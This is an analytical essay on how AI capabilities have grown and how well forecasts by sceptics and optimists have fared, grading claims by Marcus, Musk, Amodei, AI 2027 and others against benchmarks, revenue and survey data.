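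The AI Index reports results, while the AI100 panel describes the methods that produce them. A method can produce better results each year while needing more compute, as the scaling laws predict. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but expects the next ones to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Longer reasoning also takes compute, so this shift would change how companies use their machines but might not reduce how many they need.

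The AI Index doesn't show progress everywhere either. Models still struggle to tell the time and manage plans with many steps, and robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. Both reports also mainly describe other people's work. The Index compiles results that were months old when it appeared, and the AI100 panel warns that its report will be out of date by the time people read it.

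The AI100 panel's most pessimistic finding is that AI's effect does not appear in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and that AI "is not yet paying its way". This counts against the view that high test scores quickly turn into economic output. It is weaker evidence about whether the models are still improving, because companies take time to reorganise around a new tool, and Globaia notes that few business functions use agents yet. National statistics also miss some of the benefit. The AI Index puts the value of generative AI to American consumers at $172 billion a year, much of it from free tools that hardly register in economic output.

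The leading AI companies' revenue has grown faster each year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold by May 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so as Anthropic's share increases, the combined growth rate rises even if neither company's does.

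### How much came from scale?

None of these measures can show how much of the improvement came from scale. The Capabilities Index comes closest, because it allows models with and without reasoning to be compared directly. GPT-4.5, trained with about ten times GPT-4's compute and two years of better methods, scored 11.4 points more than GPT-4. The first full version of o1 scored 13.6 points more than the version of GPT-4o from four months earlier, which OpenAI probably used as its base. Reasoning therefore seems to have raised scores more than a tenfold increase in training compute did, though o1 also used far more compute for each answer.

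Comparisons between companies are even less clear. Grok 4 scored 146.9 in July 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 a month later and probably took much less compute to train, but the two models also differed in data and methods.

METR found that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before, and so rules out faster scaling as the reason progress sped up. But compute kept growing, and it may have contributed as much to each year's progress as it always had.

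Researchers would need the details of each training run to separate these effects, and companies are publishing fewer of those details. The AI Index reports that major developers' average openness score in an annual review fell from 58 to 40 points in a year. The companies with the most capable models often disclosed the least, withholding details such as the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

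## How have the predictions of both sides turned out?

Sceptics have mostly been right that AI models would stay unreliable and that human-level AI would not arrive by the dates its promoters gave, but mostly wrong about money and about which tasks models would never manage. Optimists have predicted test scores fairly well, but they have repeatedly expected AI to replace people at work much sooner than it did.

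### How to grade a prediction

To be graded, a prediction needs a date and an outcome people can check, but a claim that something can't happen needs no date, because one counterexample refutes it. In the table, "right" and "wrong" mean the outcome is clear, "open" means the date hasn't passed, and "too vague" means two people who agree on the facts could still disagree about the grade.

| Who and when | Claim | Due | Grade in late 2026 |
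|---|---|---|---|
| Jerome Pesenti, 2019 | The compute behind the largest experiments can't keep growing tenfold a year | No date | Right |
| Jerome Pesenti, 2019 | Nobody can afford a nine- or ten-figure experiment | No date | Wrong about nine figures |
| Yann LeCun, 2022 | No successor of GPT-3 will learn from text that an object moves with the table under it | No date | Wrong by 2023 |
| Gary Marcus, 2022 | GPT-4 will often make things up | GPT-4's release | Right |
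| Gary Marcus, 2022 | Programmers won't be able to connect GPT-4 reliably to other software | GPT-4's release | Too vague |
| Gary Marcus, New Year 2025 | The valuations of major AI companies could start to fall | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will outdo radiologists, so people should stop training them | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Wrong about the jobs |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Wrong |
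| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI will write 90 per cent of code | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Julian Schrittwieser, 2025 | Models will be able to work alone for eight hours | Mid-2026 | Right by METR's measure |
| AI 2027, 2025 | The best model will score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Wrong |
| AI 2027, 2025 | The leading AI company will have $18 billion of annualised revenue | End of 2025 | Right |
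| Anthropic, 2025 | AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Open |
| Miles Brundage, 2024 | AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks | End of 2027 | Open |

Most of these claims are famous, so counting how many each side got right would mean little. The reasons for the grades are more useful.

Two of Pesenti's four claims can't be graded, because his point about efficiency can be read in two ways and his remark about common sense wasn't a prediction.

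### Marcus and the faults that remain

Marcus publishes lists of predictions, which makes his record easier to check than most. On Christmas Day 2022, three months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus (2022), in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, guaranteed that "minds will be blown". He also made seven gloomy predictions, which come down to this:

1. GPT-4 will make stupid mistakes that are hard to foresee.
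2. Its reasoning about objects, people and mathematics will be unreliable.
3. It will often make things up.
4. Programmers won't be able to connect it reliably to databases and other software.
5. It won't be a general intelligence. Without outside help it won't drive a car reliably or beat Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy.
6. Nobody will be able to make it follow human values reliably.
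7. Scaling will turn out to be only part of the way to AGI, which will also need built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning.

Marcus was right that GPT-4 would make mistakes, reason unreliably, invent facts, lack general intelligence and leave the problem of human values unsolved. Even GPT-4o, a later version, solved only about 5 per cent of the ARC puzzles that most people find easy. His prediction about connecting GPT-4 to other software is harder to judge. Developers soon connected it to search engines and databases, but Marcus had written "reliably" without saying what error rate he meant. He calls his last prediction pending.

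Most of the successful predictions don't specify how often a model will fail, so they can't be used to measure how quickly the faults are shrinking. A prediction that a model will still make stupid mistakes is correct whether the model fails one time in five or one time in a thousand. Marcus later reissued the essay as *What to expect when you're expecting*, with "GPT-5" in place of "GPT-4" and a few lines trimmed. The list fits GPT-5 too, which still made things up even though it scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

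Marcus hoped that if all seven predictions came true, the field would realise "that it is time to move on". That doesn't follow, because a method can have every fault on the list and still be improving faster than any alternative. A laboratory choosing what to build next needs to know about both the faults and the improvement.

For 2024, Marcus predicted many models at GPT-4's level, a price war, modest profits and no model that deserved the name GPT-5. In *Review of past predictions*, he judged that all seven of his predictions for the year were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3. He deserves credit for the GPT-5 prediction, because many enthusiasts expected the model that year and OpenAI didn't release it until August 2025. But his description of 2024 as a year of "incremental changes" is hard to accept. By that December, o1 scored 16.5 points more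 than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 later added only about 7 more.

He then made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. By his own count in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he got sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence ones right. Nine of the seventeen say that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, hallucinations or light regulation in the United States. Predictions of that kind usually come true over a single year. Marcus expects to do less well in 2026 and has listed this as one of his predictions.

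### Money

The sceptics' worst mistakes have been about money. Marcus predicted with medium confidence that valuations of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025. OpenAI's rose from $300 billion in April to $500 billion in October, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Marcus had earlier been unsure that OpenAI could raise another large sum. After it did so at a valuation of more than $150 billion, he admitted being "flat out wrong about investors".

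Pesenti made a similar mistake about nine-figure experiments. Both men based their predictions of spending on the AI that existed, while investors were paying for what they hoped it would become. Marcus now expects people to remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble. That looks doubtful after a year of steep growth in both spending and revenue, although a crash would lead many people to agree with him.

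### Tasks that models would never manage

GPT-4 disproved LeCun's bold, specific claim about the table within about a year. People often write about moving furniture, spilled drinks and things that fall off shelves, and a model can apparently infer the rest. GPT-4's correct answer shows that LeCun's reason for expecting failure was too simple, although one answer doesn't show that the model understood physics.

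In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued with Marcus about what such failures mean. Alexander had predicted that OpenAI would quickly fix the many flaws of its image generator, DALL-E. As evidence, he noted in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* that later models had fixed most of the flaws Marcus had once listed in GPT. Marcus accepted that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, but he didn't think the underlying problem had gone away.

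Both sides could be right, because they were predicting different things. Alexander's prediction was about the examples on a list, which anyone can check. It's harder to check whether an underlying problem remains. Once a critic publishes an example, a later model may learn the answer from the discussion of it, so success on the old list is weaker evidence than it seems. But if the critic responds to every success with a new example, no result can count against him. He would need to say in advance how many new examples, and of what kind, a model must get right.

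### Promises about work

Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists. Hinton had treated the job as a single task, but a program that is very good at finding tumours on scans may still be unable to discuss the patient with a surgeon or take responsibility for the diagnosis.

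Self-driving cars also took longer than promised. The million robotaxis Musk promised for 2020 did not appear that year. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, but at the start of 2025 Marcus expected them to stay in a modest number of cities, mainly in good weather. Musk's promise failed on its date and scale, but that doesn't show that the goal is impossible. Every year since 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has graded his own predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight against the dates he gave for them, and he intends to continue until 2050. Few people on either side of the AI debate have done anything comparable.

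The promises for 2025 were about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. Newport recalls in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, announced a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Programmers did get useful agents, but other office workers got nothing as good. In one of Newport's examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes trying to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website and failed.

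Assessments of AI agents became outdated almost as quickly as the promises made about them. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop", but two months later he called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession", according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). During 2025 many experts came to expect AGI later than they had before, then changed their minds again within months.

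In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code in three to six months. The prediction failed partly because it didn't specify whether "the code" meant the code at Anthropic or all the code in the world. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marks the claim false "in the relevant sense" and says that the number of lines isn't the right measure. A company can generate many lines of code without needing fewer programmers.

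Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, did better with a forecast that also sounded extreme when he made it. He extended METR's trend to predict that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. In April, METR's longest measured time horizon, at 50 per cent success, reached about 17 hours, which is imprecise but well past eight. Unlike Hinton and Benioff, who predicted what employers would do with the technology, he predicted a measurement.

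### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company that automates its own programming in early 2027 and has a superintelligence by the end of that year. *AI 2027* gives numbers for many of the steps, so anyone can compare the story with events.

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the year in its title was earlier than the team's central forecast. The team's rough median for an AI that could outdo a company's best programmers was 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's own was 2030. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

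Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. For each one it calculated a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in April 2025, and the scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June. OpenAI got there in October, so it took six months to make about two months of the scenario's progress.

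The AI Futures Project averaged its results across categories and found that events had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75 per cent. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, and it cared more about what models could do. That weighting is defensible, but it makes the 65 per cent figure partly a judgement about which predictions matter.

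The largest errors and successes were these:

- **Software.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real programs, rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual record was 74.5, so models made less than a fifth of the expected gain.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- **Time horizons.** METR's measure at 80 per cent success grew 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from the group's model. But the graph that the group had published contained an error, and against that graph the pace was only 0.66.
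- **Speeding up AI research.** Progress was behind the scenario, mainly because the group decided that it had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the grades were unflattering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) puts the pace of events at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's, and Kokotajlo uses about 75. The group had removed older predictions from the calculation, including the very inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores, so these figures aren't evidence that events had begun to catch up with the scenario. The update also records errors outside technology. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The biggest error was about public concern, which a survey suggests has barely grown.

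Kokotajlo had some credibility from an earlier forecast. In 2021 he described what he expected from AI over the next five years, and *Introducing AI 2027* claims that he got nearly all of it right. Scott Alexander, who wrote that assessment, also helped to write *AI 2027*, so he wasn't a neutral judge. The misses he lists include two events that happened in late 2022, earlier than Kokotajlo expected: AI beating people at Diplomacy, which he predicted for 2025, and the United States restricting chip exports to China, which he predicted for mid-2024.

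The grades so far cover the less controversial part of *AI 2027*. Its boldest claim is that once AI can do the programming, research speeds up so much that superintelligence follows within a year. A steady pace of 65 or 75 per cent through 2025 and 2026 can't test that claim. If the 75 per cent pace continued, an AI company would start to prefer losing its human programmers to losing its AI ones in mid-2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

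### When everyone answers the same questions

Most of these predictions come from people who chose what to predict and when, which distorts the record. Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025 and found one correct and one partly correct. Most of the others overestimated AI's progress. One person gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Another predicted a score of 75 per cent on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, but the best score was about 37. But as Taylor warns, people who expect striking progress are more likely to make striking predictions about the year ahead.

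A survey gives a better sample because everyone answers the same questions. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI results in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench, 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
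| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Computer security contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

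The survey's respondents were as enthusiastic as the people on Taylor's list. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet they overestimated only one of the five test scores. Timing partly explains this, because OpenAI announced o3's results around the time the survey opened, and those results had already raised the FrontierMath record to 24 per cent and the SWE-bench record to 72 per cent.

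Forecasters who expected AI to be able to do any job by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this to happen later. Optimists and sceptics can agree about next year's test scores because they mainly differ over whether high scores lead to AI that can do any job.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but the forecasts would have been too low even with the correct one, about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Even the forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19 billion, and it grew almost fivefold. So sceptics weren't the only ones who failed to foresee how much people would pay for AI.

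Forecasters have continued to guess too low in 2026. In January Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the survey, predicted that METR's longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than twice the previous record, and she conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecast had been too low. She had also predicted a record score of 169 on Epoch AI's index, and the record reached 174 in November.

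Cotra had been just as sure that no AI would get a paper into a leading mathematics journal in 2026. After a run of AI-written proofs in the summer, she decided that this prediction had clearly failed. When she checked its wording, she found the result more ambiguous than she had assumed, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

### What AI researchers expect

Sceptics often cite a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Of the 475 participants, 67 per cent worked in universities and 19 per cent in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij’s Shortform*. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports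 that just over half were from North America.

The 76 per cent may be based on answers from fewer than 475 people. AAAI (2025) let participants choose which themes to answer questions about, and only 31 per cent chose the one on robots and other AI with a physical body. AAAI (2025) warns of bias in that group, since people pick the subjects they care about. The answers about AGI could be biased in the same way.

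The question's wording allows both senses of "scaling suffices". A researcher who thinks larger models need better training methods could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI from companies that make those improvements every year. The question also has no date, so nobody can ever prove the answer wrong. The survey is good evidence that confidence in scaling was a minority view among academic researchers when AAAI asked. It is much weaker evidence that the majority was right, particularly because the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before most of the gains from reasoning models.

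The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts and asks them questions whose answers can later be checked. The panel expects AI's share of American electricity use to rise from 1 to 7 per cent by 2030, and the share of working hours in which people use AI to rise from 2 to 18 per cent. But experts can be wrong. Epoch AI cites a study in which biology experts and forecasters with excellent records both badly underestimated how much AI models could help with dangerous biological work.

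### Moving definitions, and a bet that tries to fix them

In 2022 Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, offered him a $500,000 bet against that prediction. According to Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. In 2025 Musk said that AI smarter than any human at anything might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure".

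His prediction has changed from AGI to a system smarter than one person, and then to one smarter than everybody. Taylor marks the claim about 2025 as only "mostly false", because models are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. People can therefore argue that the prediction succeeded or failed, depending on which abilities they choose.

Sceptics can also interpret their predictions in their own favour. Marcus said there might be no "GPT-5 level" model in 2025. He meant a model generally agreed to be an enormous leap in everything, so OpenAI could release a model called GPT-5 without refuting him. He also counts the rise of neurosymbolic, or hybrid, AI in his favour. But if AlphaGo counts as a hybrid, so does almost every leading product, and all of those would count as evidence for his view.

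In March 2025, Anthropic more specifically predicted systems by late 2026 or early 2027 with abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines" that could also work alone for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, restates it in testable form, and estimates about a 6 per cent chance that it will come true.

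The best attempt to fix the definition in advance is a bet between Marcus and Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

- Four are things an ordinary adult might do: follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write an accurate short biography, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
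- Two need an expert: write a persuasive legal brief without invented cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who can't program.
- Four are at the limit of human ability: write Pulitzer-quality books, write an Oscar-quality screenplay, make a Nobel-quality discovery, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Brundage wins. Even if models manage the six easier tasks and the proofs, he still needs a great book, screenplay or discovery. The judges, whom both men have to approve, can take months to decide and consult anyone they like. They must count a task as done if a system could do it at a reasonable cost, even if no company has built one. At the end of 2025 Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but not four of the ten. Models have since learned to play ARC's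 puzzle games, a small step towards the video game task.

Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, with the money going to charity. At those odds, he would need a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even on average. In January 2025, the 54 people who had forecast the result on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 per cent chance of winning.

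Stated probabilities make it possible to grade how confident people were, as well as whether they were right. A common method, the Brier score, is

(p − x)²

where p is the probability someone gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If AI falls short of eight tasks, a forecast of 91 per cent scores 0.83 and one of 17 per cent scores 0.03. If AI manages eight, they score 0.01 and 0.69. Someone who says every year that AGI won't arrive will be right every year until it does, and someone who always expects it next year will be wrong just as often. Counting their successes favours the first person whatever the truth about scaling, but if both had to state a probability each year, one confident mistake would cost as much as dozens of cautious ones.
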